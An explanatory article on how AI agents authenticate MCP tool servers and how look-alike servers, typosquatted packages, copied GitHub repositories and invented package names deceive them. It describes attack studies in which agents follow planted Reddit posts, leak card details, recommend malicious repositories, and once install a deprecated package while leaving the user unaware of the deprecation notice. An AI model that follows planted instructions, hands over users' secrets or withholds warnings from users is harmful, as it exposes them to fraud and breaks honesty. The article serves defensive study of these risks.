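# How AI agents authenticate the tools they call, and how look-alike services pass their checks

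## How an agent calls outside services, and what there is to authenticate

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function that a service offers to agents, such as searching a mailbox, looking up an account or sending a payment. Authentication means establishing that the party at the other end of a connection is who or what it appears to be. A service commonly authenticates its user with a password or a code. When an agent calls a tool, its user also has good reason to want the service authenticated, because the agent sends it data and sometimes money, then acts on what it returns.

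Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, use a working definition of an agent as software that calls a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. The model produces only text. The software reads an action out of that text, carries it out, and returns the result to the model, which then produces text for the next step. An analysis they cite, covering 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, found that tools which change the state of the world rose from 27% to 65% of usage. A call to the wrong service may therefore do something that is hard to undo.

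### One exchange, step by step

Most agents that use outside tools can reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling tools on outside servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

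The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It connects the agent to services and sends the agent's tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that talks only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. It also keeps the full conversation with the host, while a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

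Suppose a payment company called AcmePay runs a server at mcp.acmepay.example. The host must first learn that this server exists. MCP does not define how, so somebody must supply the address by other means, such as typing it into the host's settings. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, aims to fill this gap.

The host can then send its first request. Older versions of MCP began with a handshake and kept a session open. The July 2026 revision dropped both, so each request now stands alone. A host may send an optional `server/discover` request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports and, usually, the name of its software. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the server reports this name itself, that the protocol does not verify it, and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions.

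Next the host asks for the tool list, with a request named `tools/list`. AcmePay's server might return an entry like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Pay an invoice from the user's AcmePay balance.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee_account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "invoice_number": { "type": "string" }
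    },
    "required": ["payee_account", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The last part is the schema, a machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool accepts. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a few more fields, including a display title, icons and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It requires clients to distrust the annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Whoever runs the server writes all of these fields. The standard definition has no field for a signature or for a verified name of the provider, the person or organisation that operates the service and is responsible for it.

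Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how the host fetches the tools of all connected servers and combines them into a single list for the model. AcmePay's `send_payment` is now listed with the tools of every other server, and the model chooses from the list by reading it. The model's output names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host intercepts that output, identifies the server the tool belongs to and sends it a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the host adds to the conversation for the model to read.

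The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the user the arguments before sending them. Neither is required, and the protocol does not prescribe how a host should consult its user.

### Programs on the user's machine and services on the network

MCP servers come in two forms, and they leave the host with different things to authenticate.

A local server is a program on the user's own machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output, so no network address is involved. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) places such a server inside the same trust boundary as the host. This arrangement is risky because many local servers are software that the user has downloaded from somebody else, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best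 Practices* warns that they run with the same privileges as the client. A malicious server can do harm as soon as it starts, before the model has called any tool. Hosts that offer one-click installation must therefore show the exact command in full and wait for approval before running it. Authenticating a local server is mostly a matter of checking that the program is the one the provider published.

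A remote server runs on the provider's machines, and the host reaches it at an endpoint, the network address to which it sends a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires each server to have a single such address and each client to post every message to it as a separate web request. The host never handles the provider's code, but it can check the address, the credentials presented by the machine there, and the answers it returns. The provider can replace everything behind the address without changing any files on the user's machine.

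The two forms can combine. A local program may do nothing except forward calls to a remote service, so a user who has verified the program still needs to verify the service.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Nearly every technical check on a service rests on public-key cryptography. The owner of a key pair keeps one key private and publishes the other. The owner can use the private key to sign a file or message, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the content since. To show whose key it is, a certificate binds the public key to a name, usually a domain name such as acmepay.example, in a signed statement. The host must be able to check that signature too, so it needs a trust root, a set of public keys that it accepts in advance as able to vouch for others. When a host opens an encrypted web connection,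 the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This confirms that the host has reached the domain in the address, but shows very little about who runs it.

How much a signature tells the checker therefore depends on what was signed and which key signed it. Metere (2026) gives an example in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*: "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." Metere works for Enclawed, which has its own admission system for MCP servers and so a commercial interest in the argument, but the observation is true regardless.

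### The payment example

A small firm tells its agent to pay a supplier's invoice through AcmePay. The task needs three services. The agent reads the invoice through an email service, looks up the supplier's account number in the firm's ledger and calls AcmePay's `send_payment`. It then records the payment in the ledger and notifies the supplier by email.

Somebody else has registered the domain acme-pay.example, with a hyphen, and runs a server at mcp.acme-pay.example. The server offers a tool named `send_payment`, with AcmePay's description and schema copied character for character. It also has a valid certificate, because its operator does control the hyphenated domain. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) study this kind of attacker, who does not tamper with the host, the model, the genuine server or the network, and only operates another server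 that the same client can see. They call it provider misbinding when a request meant for one provider goes to another provider's tool.

Suppose the false server is in the host's configuration and the call goes there. Its operator now has the supplier's account number, the amount and the invoice number. The server can reply that the payment went through and add a plausible reference number. If AcmePay publishes a schema for its results, the host should validate the reply against it, but a false receipt in the right format will pass. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also lets a server respond to a call by requesting further input, which the host collects from the user before it retries the call. The look-alike's operator can therefore question the user through the user's own trusted application, in the middle of a payment the user requested.

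The damage also spreads to genuine services. The false receipt enters the conversation, and the model relies on it for the next steps, marking the invoice as paid in the genuine ledger and telling the supplier so through the genuine email service. Both services work correctly, but the ledger entry and the email are false. MCP's separation between servers gives little protection here, because the model carries the values across and the servers never need to contact one another. The protocol is meant to work this way. The July 2026 announcement advises developers who need continuity between calls to have one tool return an identifier and let the model pass it to the next.

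Suppose instead that AcmePay is genuine but the ledger is a copy that returns the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's. The agent calls the real `send_payment` at the real address, every check on AcmePay succeeds, and the money goes to the attacker. Authenticating only the service that moves the money would not prevent this. A careful model, or a person reading the confirmation prompt, might notice that the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the ledger, but none of the checks on AcmePay compares the two.

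### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether the AcmePay service is authentic may be asking any of four things:

1. Is this the endpoint I addressed?
2. Who operates it?
3. Is this the tool the user meant?
4. Does it still behave as it did when somebody approved it?

The answers don't always agree. If the hyphenated address is the one in the host's settings, a connection to the look-alike reaches the endpoint that the host addressed. The look-alike may also behave consistently from the day it was approved, recording every payment it receives, and still be the wrong company's tool. Conversely, the genuine AcmePay could sell its domain and business to a stranger who keeps the address, the tool and, for a while, the behaviour, so that only the operator changes.

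Metere divides the problem slightly differently, into three checks. The encrypted web connection establishes whether the host reached the named endpoint. OAuth, the standard by which users grant applications access to their accounts, establishes whether the user may use the server. Metere's own proposal adds a check on whether the user's organisation has authorised the server as a provider of tools. The OAuth check runs in the opposite direction from the four questions above, because it concerns what the user proves to the service. An organisation's authorisation of a service is only as reliable as the inquiry behind it. It can substitute for knowledge of the operator if an administrator actually investigated who the operator was. Metere also leaves open whether an authorised server behaves well within the tools it is permitted to offer.

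The following sections cover which of these four questions each check settles, because a check may settle one without helping to settle the others.

### Look-alikes, unregistered services and later changes

A look-alike service copies another service's name, description, schema or address to be used in its place. The copy can be partial, because the deception relies mostly on a familiar name in a familiar place. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who finds a registry (a directory of published services) that does not authenticate the people who register, and lists a malicious server there as "github-mcp-server".

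An unregistered service is one that no registry or administrator trusted by the user has listed or approved, though it may be honest. Canale and Soulis repeat a security vendor's figures for nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and some servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor sells such inventories and so has an interest in finding gaps in them, but the pattern is believable because developers install what they need. Nobody other than the person who installed an unregistered service has asked who operates it. Some look-alikes are unregistered, but a look-alike listed in a registry the user trusts is not, as the false GitHub server shows.

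A post-approval change, also called a rug pull, occurs when a service behaves well until someone approves it and then changes its definition or behaviour. Hosts fetch tool lists repeatedly (the example in the MCP documentation gives a list a life of five minutes), and the list may differ each time. A server can announce that its tools have changed, but the server itself sends this notification, and only to clients that have asked for it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the user approves a server once, and the protocol doesn't require the host to ask again when a definition changes, even if the server honestly announces the change. A change in behaviour is harder still to detect when the definition stays the same. AcmePay's `send_payment` could start sending every tenth payment somewhere else while its name, description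 and schema in the tool list remained exactly as the user approved them.

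## What people see and what agents read when they judge a service

Before agents called services, a person usually had to decide whether a website was real. The browser displayed the address, a padlock and an occasional warning, and the page added a logo and a familiar layout. An agent that calls AcmePay through MCP gets much less evidence, which may make it easier to fool than a person. But twenty years of research on phishing (luring people to fraudulent copies of websites) suggests that people mostly don't make good use of the signals they see, so the difference may be smaller than it appears.

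### Why an agent might be easier to fool

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper pays the invoice by hand and lands on a copy of AcmePay's website. The forger has to match the layout, wording and login procedure the bookkeeper remembers, use a plausible address, and avoid triggering a browser warning. These cues are only loosely related, so getting one right doesn't guarantee getting the others right. The bookkeeper doesn't need to know which cue is wrong, because a vague feeling that the page looks odd is reason enough to stop and phone somebody.

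In the payment example, the agent chooses a service by its name, description and schema. The look-alike copies all three exactly, so the agent can't use them to tell the services apart. The hyphen in the look-alike's address might reveal the copy, but the model sees the address only if the host includes it in the model's input. The host's certificate check doesn't help either, because it can only pass or fail a certificate, and a valid certificate passes even if the domain looks suspicious.

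Agents that run the same model will probably read the same tool list in much the same way, so a look-alike service that deceives one of them is likely to deceive most. People differ more, so among a thousand customers of a fake bank, somebody may notice the trick and report it.

This is a reasonable argument about an attentive person. Whether people are attentive is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it repeatedly.

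### How well people read the cues

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 university staff and students a series of websites and asked which were genuine. Of the 19 scored sites, seven were real, nine came from actual phishing attacks and three were fakes built by the researchers. Participants judged 11.6 sites correctly on average, compared with the 9.5 expected from random guessing. They knew to look for fakes, so ordinary users would presumably do worse.

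The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, spelled with two v's in place of the w. Twenty of the 22 participants accepted it, and only one person noticed the double v. Seventeen mentioned the page's content, and two of them took its animated bear as evidence that the site was real, because they thought it would be hard to copy. Six clicked a security company's seal, which opened a real page about the real bank's certificate. Another followed a link to the Chinese version, landed on the real bank's site and concluded that a "fake website could never be this good".

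The five participants who judged pages by their content alone, without ever looking at the address bar, received the five lowest scores. This counts against the argument that rich cues help people judge a service, because the forgers had copied the layout and wording. The same cues also misled people about honest sites. A real E*Trade page, designed for mobile phones without graphics and hosted on another company's domain, looked fraudulent to 77% of participants.

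Judging websites in a classroom is not the same as risking one's own password. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, came closer to real conditions. They asked 67 customers of one bank to carry out routine online banking tasks, 28 of them with their own accounts and the rest with test accounts in an assigned role. Software on the laptop then made three successive logins look increasingly dangerous:

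- It removed every sign of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. All 63 people whose responses the researchers could verify entered their passwords.
- It removed the picture that each customer had chosen for the bank to display at login, and put up a notice about maintenance instead. Of 60 people, 58 entered their passwords.
- It replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning about the site's certificate. Of 57 people, 30 went on and entered their passwords.

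Among those using their own accounts, only 8 of 22 continued past the warning. The true figure may be lower, since the researchers left out three people in this group whose responses they could not confirm. Everyone encountered the clues in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made some people more suspicious by the time the warning appeared. Even so, many people stopped when a page blocked their way, though they had not reacted to a missing sign.

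Earlier studies were small and used browsers that nobody uses any more. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues worked at Google, so they could run the experiment in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019) in Chrome itself. Some websites hold an extended validation certificate, for which the issuer also verifies the legal entity behind the site, and Chrome displayed that entity's name beside the address. For two weeks, the researchers hid the name from 1% of users on Chrome's main release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of browsers in each group. Users submitted forms on these sites at almost the same rate, in 43.49% of page visits without the name and 43.45% with it. Hiding the name also didn't make them significantly less willing to fill in saved card details or download files.

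Thompson and colleagues also surveyed 1,180 Americans about a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The address belongs to TinyURL, a link-shortening service, because the last parts of a domain name determine who controls it, and any domain owner can put "google.com" in front of theirs. When asked to identify the website, 85% of respondents answered Google. The researchers tested seven ways of displaying the address, most designed to emphasise the part that shows who owns it, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in.

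People should have paid more attention to the address. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that the full domain name is the only part of a web address that gives identity information a forger cannot falsify. Their participants were confident that they could read it, but still fell for several ways of disguising it. A hyphen may be enough to disguise an address. In *Deceit and Deception*, a large phishing study, addresses such as www-wellsfargo.com could earn high ratings for authenticity when they fitted the content of the page. AcmePay's look-alike uses the same trick.

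The padlock had a different weakness. It was accurate, but people misunderstood it. In a survey of 1,880 people by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (*It builds trust with the customers*), 89% had misconceptions about its meaning. The padlock indicated an encrypted connection that outsiders could not read or alter, but many people thought it meant the site was trustworthy. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted, and nearly all phishing sites used encryption too, so the padlock couldn't help people tell honest sites from dishonest ones. Google therefore planned to replace it with a neutral settings icon from September 2023, while Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure.

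### Agents on phishing pages

Agents that operate a web browser are the closest comparison to the people in these studies, since they at least receive a page and an address. Researchers tested agents and people on different pages, so the failure rates can't show whether agents or people perform better, but they do give some idea of how agents fail.

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Computer Use, Anthropic's agent for operating a computer. They entrusted it with a card number and an address, built a website for a fictitious refrigerator with a form asking for card details, and planted Reddit posts that directed agents to the site. The agent entered the card details in all 10 trials when it arrived through a post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the link directly.

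The website was the same in both conditions, so its appearance cannot explain the difference. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents' trust in established platforms. They may be right, but the post also told agents to continue to the linked site, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that instruction from that of Reddit's name. The fake refrigerator company also had no real counterpart, so the result is better evidence that agents follow planted instructions than that they cannot recognise a copy. A companion test better addresses whether an agent can notice that something looks wrong. The researchers offered a supposed VPN program on a deliberately suspicious site, and in all 10 trials the agent followed a Reddit post to the site, then downloaded and ran the file.

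*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) is a more direct test. The researchers invented 15 services, from banks to health providers, and built phishing pages for them with eight kinds of giveaway, including a one-letter misspelling, the wrong domain ending, visually similar characters, a misleading subdomain and a certificate warning. Each phishing case had a legitimate twin that differed only in using the authentic site. The agents received the page's address, text and form fields, and the researchers counted a leak only when an agent submitted the user's information.

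All seven models leaked, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-luna. They leaked both when the user told them to log in at a given address and when the user asked them to sort an inbox without mentioning logging in. Asking the models to be cautious had a serious drawback, because it could leave almost all the legitimate tasks undone.

When the user had asked for a login, giving the agent the services' trusted domains and explicit instructions to verify them reduced both leaks and false refusals for most models. The agent could then compare an address with the correct one instead of judging whether it looked right. Because the agent received the domains and instructions together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

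A further test suggests that having the correct address available does not, alone, help agents much. In this test, a phishing message concerned a task that really did need doing, and the genuine address was in the user's stored account information or an earlier email. To succeed, the agent had to ignore the link in the message and log in at the genuine site without leaking anything. Agents succeeded in 0% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the model.

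Some agents never receive the cue that worked best on people. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) examined eight popular products, including ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser. They counted a problem only if the agent exposed its user to a risk that the underlying browser would have prevented. In one test, they asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a page that linked to two other domains, one ordinary and one that could present a self-signed certificate, which a site issues to itself without an outside authority vouching for it. Across all their tests, they found 30 vulnerabilities, at least one in every product.

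Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* reports that six of the eight agents showed no warning on a known phishing test page, and two showed none for revoked certificates. Most of the bank customers who used their own accounts had stopped at a full-page warning, so an agent without one lacks a useful protection. Ukani and colleagues attribute such problems to companies that modify complex browsers with little experience of building them. A disabled warning is therefore a defect in the software around the model, which developers can fix without improving the model's ability to spot fakes.

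### Password managers and passkeys

A person and a model both read an address and judge it. Ordinary software can simply compare two addresses character by character. It will find that mcp.acmepay.example and mcp.acme-pay.example differ at the ninth character, however similar they look and however busy the user is.

Password managers already work this way. They store each password with the address of its site. When the bookkeeper opens a login page, the manager offers a password only if the page's domain matches the stored one. It would offer nothing on the bankofthevvest.com page, which 20 of 22 people accepted. The user can still bypass this check by looking up the password and pasting it in by hand.

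A passkey removes that option. When a user registers one, the user's device creates a key pair for that particular site, which receives only the public key. At each login:

1. The site sends a random challenge.
2. The browser looks for a passkey registered for the domain of the page the user is on.
3. If it finds one and the user approves, the device signs the challenge together with the address of the page.
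4. The site verifies the signature, the challenge and the address.

A look-alike would gain nothing by requesting a challenge from the real AcmePay and passing it on to the bookkeeper, because the browser would find no AcmePay passkey for the hyphenated domain. The bookkeeper can't be talked into handing over a secret, because there is none to type or paste.

An agent can benefit from the same matching if the software keeps the secret away from the model. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), browsing agents cannot read the browser's saved passwords directly, but they can log in using autofill. The browser then does the matching, and the model doesn't need to know the password. The agents in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues and by Li and colleagues held the secrets as readable text and could type them into any form.

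Code can check an address exactly against a list of authorised ones, which is the best argument against the claim that machine-readable signals are weak. The benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues defines a leak by such a comparison. Each service *b* has a set *A(b)* of authorised destinations, and sending the service's information to a destination *d* is a leak whenever *d* ∉ *A(b)*. Given the set, a few lines of code in the host could apply that rule to every submission. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that developers restrict agents to a list of trusted domains instead of trying to block known bad ones. The advantage depends on code making the comparison, because a model that reads the same address as text can overlook a misspelling much as a person can.

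Exact matching has limits too. A password manager can withhold a password from a fake AcmePay, but the fake can accept any login, or skip the login, and ask for the invoice details. Card numbers are harder to protect than passwords because people use the same card with many merchants, so a browser can't tie it to a single domain. Exact matching also rejects genuine services that use an unexpected address. The genuine E*Trade page that most people mistook for a fake was on another company's domain, so a strict comparison with E*Trade's own domain would have rejected it too. If this happens often, users learn to override the check.

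### Descriptive signals and bound signals

The bear on the bank's home page and the description of `send_payment` both describe a service, and anyone can copy them. Only a particular party can produce a bound signal, because the check depends on something that party controls, such as a private key or a domain. A signal is not bound if the operator of a look-alike could present the same one and still pass the check.

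| Signal | Who can produce it | What the look-alike achieves by copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, description and schema | Anyone who runs a server | Its tool reads exactly like AcmePay's |
| Logo or security seal on a web page | Anyone who builds a page | Its page looks like AcmePay's |
| The domain acmepay.example, verified over an encrypted connection | Whoever controls that domain and the matching private key | Nothing, because its server cannot prove control of the domain |
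| A login with the user's AcmePay passkey | The user's device, for a page on AcmePay's domain | Nothing, because no passkey matches its own domain |

Whether a signal is descriptive or bound doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine reads it. For example, a schema is machine-readable but purely descriptive, while the domain in the address bar is bound, even though 85% of the people in the TinyURL survey misread it. Agents are at a disadvantage when they must choose by descriptive signals, because they receive few of them and a forger can copy them perfectly. Agents can do better than people with bound signals if the host checks those signals in code and acts on the result.

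Some signals are hard to copy but still weaker than a private key. Some bank customers chose a picture for their login page that only they and the bank knew, so a forger who knew nothing about the customer could not display it. But Schechter and colleagues note that an attacker positioned between the customer and the bank could fetch the picture from the bank and show it to the customer. The picture was tied to the bank only while it stayed secret, whereas a private key never has to leave its owner.

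A signal can also be bound to the wrong party. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different American state from the well-known payments company, then obtained an extended validation certificate for it. The certificate correctly named a real legal entity, but not the one most people would have had in mind.

Bound signals are therefore useful only to someone who knows what value to expect. One participant in the study by Dhamija and colleagues typed each company's address into a second window, compared the result with the page in front of him, and judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly. A host similarly needs a record, made in advance, that AcmePay's server is at mcp.acmepay.example. If the person who set up the host instead copied the hyphenated address from a search result, the false server will match the record on every call, and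 the host will refuse the genuine one.

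## How agents find and install look-alike services

In the payment example, somebody has to put AcmePay's address in the host's settings before the agent can pay anything. The bookkeeper could copy it from AcmePay's own website, but a developer may tell a coding agent to find a server and set it up.

Setting up a local server mostly means choosing a package name. npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and its companion program npx downloads and runs whatever npm has under a given name. PyPI is the equivalent registry for Python. Agents also install skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular task. Skills aren't MCP servers, but people look for both in similar places and some attackers publish both.

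A look-alike service can reach an agent through a package name that resembles the real one, a copied code repository, a listing in a public directory, the agent's own web search, or a name the model produces from its training data. These routes often combine, as when an agent's search finds a directory listing that points to a copied repository.

### Near-identical package names

Typosquatting means registering a name a character or two away from a popular one and waiting for somebody to type it by mistake. The practice is much older than AI agents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an experiment in which packages with such names were installed 45,334 times in two weeks across the Python, JavaScript and Ruby package systems.

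OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, records a case aimed at MCP users. The official server for GitHub had the npm name `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. The part before the slash is a scope, and only the scope's owner can publish in it. Somebody else registered `mcp-server-github`, which has no scope and so was available to the first person to register it. On installation, before the user had run anything, that package sent the computer's name and working directory to an outside address. It collected so little that it may have been a trial, but it could have run any other code at the same moment. npm worked correctly, because it delivered the package requested, but nothing checked that the requested name was the one the user had in mind.

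Attackers can sometimes imitate a service without misspelling its name. A copy of a server from the email company Postmark appeared on npm as postmark-mcp while the original was on GitHub, according to iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found*.

Agents often catch misspelled package names. Bagmar and Saraf planted wrong package names, untrusted download sources and outdated versions in the documentation of ordinary-looking Python projects, then asked coding agents to install everything the projects needed. Across nine combinations of model and host, the agents corrected blatant misspellings such as "tranformers" in essentially every run. They were less reliable with plausible variants, such as azurecore for azure-core, and they accepted untrusted sources almost everywhere.

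Detection depended on the host as much as on the model. When the researchers kept the model and changed only the host, detection of one untrusted source fell from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30. For a closely related attack, the second host had the higher detection rate. None of the hosts automatically verified package names or sources, so detection depended on the model's reading or on a person checking the command. One agent installed a typosquat and, when the researchers later asked whether it had verified the package, described in full the checks it had skipped. Bagmar and Saraf closed most of the gap with a small program that checks names, sources and versions before any installation.

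### FakeGit: copied repositories, directory listings and searching agents

Anyone can copy an open-source project on GitHub and publish it under a new account. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) described a campaign called FakeGit that did this about 7,600 times, using about 6,600 accounts. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers, and the wave of AI-themed repositories peaked in April. Island sells a security-focused browser to companies, so it gains from alarm about such campaigns, but it published a list of the repositories and digital fingerprints of the malicious files, which others can check.

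The attackers made their repositories look credible in several ways. One fake repository copied the name of a popular collection of skills that had more than 67,000 stars, GitHub's public bookmarks. The copy had 63 stars, enough to look established to somebody who hadn't seen the original. Another account had a name one character different from a real developer's and a copy of that developer's profile. Each repository's README, the introductory document on a project's front page, gave installation instructions that led to a malicious download. A supposed server for the data platform Databricks was advertised as having 263 tools, but the download contained three files and no server.

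Public directories then spread the repositories further. Island found more than 600 FakeGit listings in directories of skills and MCP servers, but could not determine whether the attackers had submitted them or the directories had collected them automatically. Some directories reproduced the full README, including the link to the malicious file. A user who checked a server against one of these directories would have seen the attacker's own text, which looked like independent confirmation.

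Other attackers have placed malicious tools in directories. Early in 2026, the security vendor Straiker found a malicious copy of a server for Oura's health-tracking rings in legitimate MCP registries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attackers had created fake copies and contributors to make the project look active. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* describes 386 malicious skills that the researcher Paul McCarty found on ClawHub, a directory for the OpenClaw assistant. McCarty blamed the lack of any security review before skills are published.

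FakeGit was new in that agents found the campaign's repositories themselves. Island asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude Code searched the web, followed results through an MCP marketplace to GitHub and opened two repositories, one harmless and one from the campaign. It recommended the harmless one but offered the other as an alternative, and repeated that repository's instructions to run a downloaded program and click past any security warning. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

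Island asked Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server without giving either one a link. Gemini's first recommendation was a FakeGit repository. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start.

These are individual demonstrations, and Island gives no failure rate. Both requests asked for something free, which may have steered the searches away from commercial providers. The agents also recommended the downloads and left the user to run them, whereas some agents install software themselves. In experiments with skills, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that assistants either installed a skill under a name they had generated themselves or searched the directory and took the top result. They never presented the results and let the user choose, although they could have.

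FakeGit passed most of the checks a careful user or agent would think to make. The repository existed, fitted the request, had some stars and appeared in a directory. The browser's certificate check also passed, because the connection led to github.com. That check can't distinguish an honest project from a copy on the same domain, where the account name after the slash identifies the publisher. Nobody compared that account with the real developer's or company's, or looked inside the download, before recommending it, though either step would have exposed the examples above.

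### MIOU: harm before the first tool call

Approval prompts for tool calls don't protect against a local server that does its damage when it starts. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two such servers, which the security vendor Apiiro found and attributed to an operation it calls MIOU. They posed as helpers that let traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster check their eligibility for token giveaways and the points they had earned towards them.

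The attack needed a user to copy one of the servers from GitHub and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude or Cursor. The rest happened in this order:

1. The host started the server, as it starts any local server.
2. The server launched a hidden task alongside its normal work.
3. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the hidden task fetched the malicious program about 18 seconds later.
4. That program installed another, which watched the clipboard and replaced any copied cryptocurrency address with one of the attackers'.

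The host launched the program because the user had told it to. The agent had not yet called a tool, so no tool approval prompt had appeared. The attack used no planted instructions, so a model better at resisting them would not have helped.

The user had already approved the server by adding it to the settings. A host that displayed the exact start-up command would have accurately shown the program the user wanted to run. But the user had no reason to believe that the program did only what its README described. Reading the code or first running it on an isolated machine might have provided one, as might the exchanges' websites, if they listed their official tools. Scanners that inspect npm and PyPI packages had no package to examine, because the attackers distributed the code only through GitHub.

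The attackers had also manipulated the evidence that users would check. A MIOU repository came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro thought a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch created to promote them, and a bot had made nearly all the code updates. Stars and recent activity are descriptive signals, like a logo, but forging them takes many accounts instead of one.

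The damage Apiiro could measure was modest. The attackers' 23 built-in addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November, though some of it may not have come from victims. Apiiro published no count of infected users. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) dates Apiiro's report to 26 November and counts 36 repositories that were live when Apiiro reported them. GitHub had removed 17 by that date.

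### MCPhantom: a genuine server that nobody maintains

An agent may install a package without searching for it, because the model's training data included many package names and the model can write one directly into an installation command. Glow Labs, the research arm of the security vendor Glow, examined transcripts of coding sessions and published its findings in November 2026 under the name MCPhantom. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes the work and includes an interview with one of the researchers.

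The servers were Anthropic's own reference examples, not look-alikes. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in them. One, in a server that lets agents control a web browser, allows an attacker to run any program on the user's machine through text that the agent reads. The maintainers had archived the code in May 2025, and when Glow Labs reported the flaws, they replied that the archived repository would receive no fixes.

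The sample contained only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have supplied the server's name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. The 98% is therefore not the rate at which agents install outdated servers, which the study doesn't report. The deprecated packages remain popular, with more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025.

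The packages would have passed every check against impersonation, because they were on npm under their real names, inside the scope of the project that wrote them. But a developer who asks for "a GitHub MCP" presumably wants the one that works. In the example that Glow Labs documents, the agent passed over the server that GitHub maintains and installed an authentic package that was not the tool the user meant.

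The host had no check to block packages that their maintainers had abandoned. In one session, the agent queried npm, received a notice that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user about the notice, so looking up a package is not enough by itself. A host could block such packages in code before the installation command runs. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, pointed out that many hosts already support checks like this and that security companies can supply them. Glow is a security company with a commercial interest in this argument, but it agrees with what Bagmar and Saraf found with their own pre-installation check.

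npm can't easily remove the old packages either. As Help Net Security explains, a package's owner can withdraw it only while weekly downloads stay below 300, nobody else co-owns it and no other public package depends on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and six owners. It is also the package whose name the squatter behind `mcp-server-github` had imitated. An attacker who wants to know which names are worth imitating can start with the ones that models still remember.

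### Names that the model invents

A model can also invent a package name. It generates names from patterns in its training text and can do so without checking a registry, so it can produce a plausible but nonexistent name as easily as a real one. For example, if a Python library called `acmepay` existed, `acmepay-client` would sound right whether or not anyone had published it.

If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and does no harm. But npm and PyPI let anyone with an email address register an unused name, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions, note which invented names recur, register one and wait for another user's agent to request it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker can observe the model's mistakes in advance, while a typosquatter has to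 guess how people will mistype a name.

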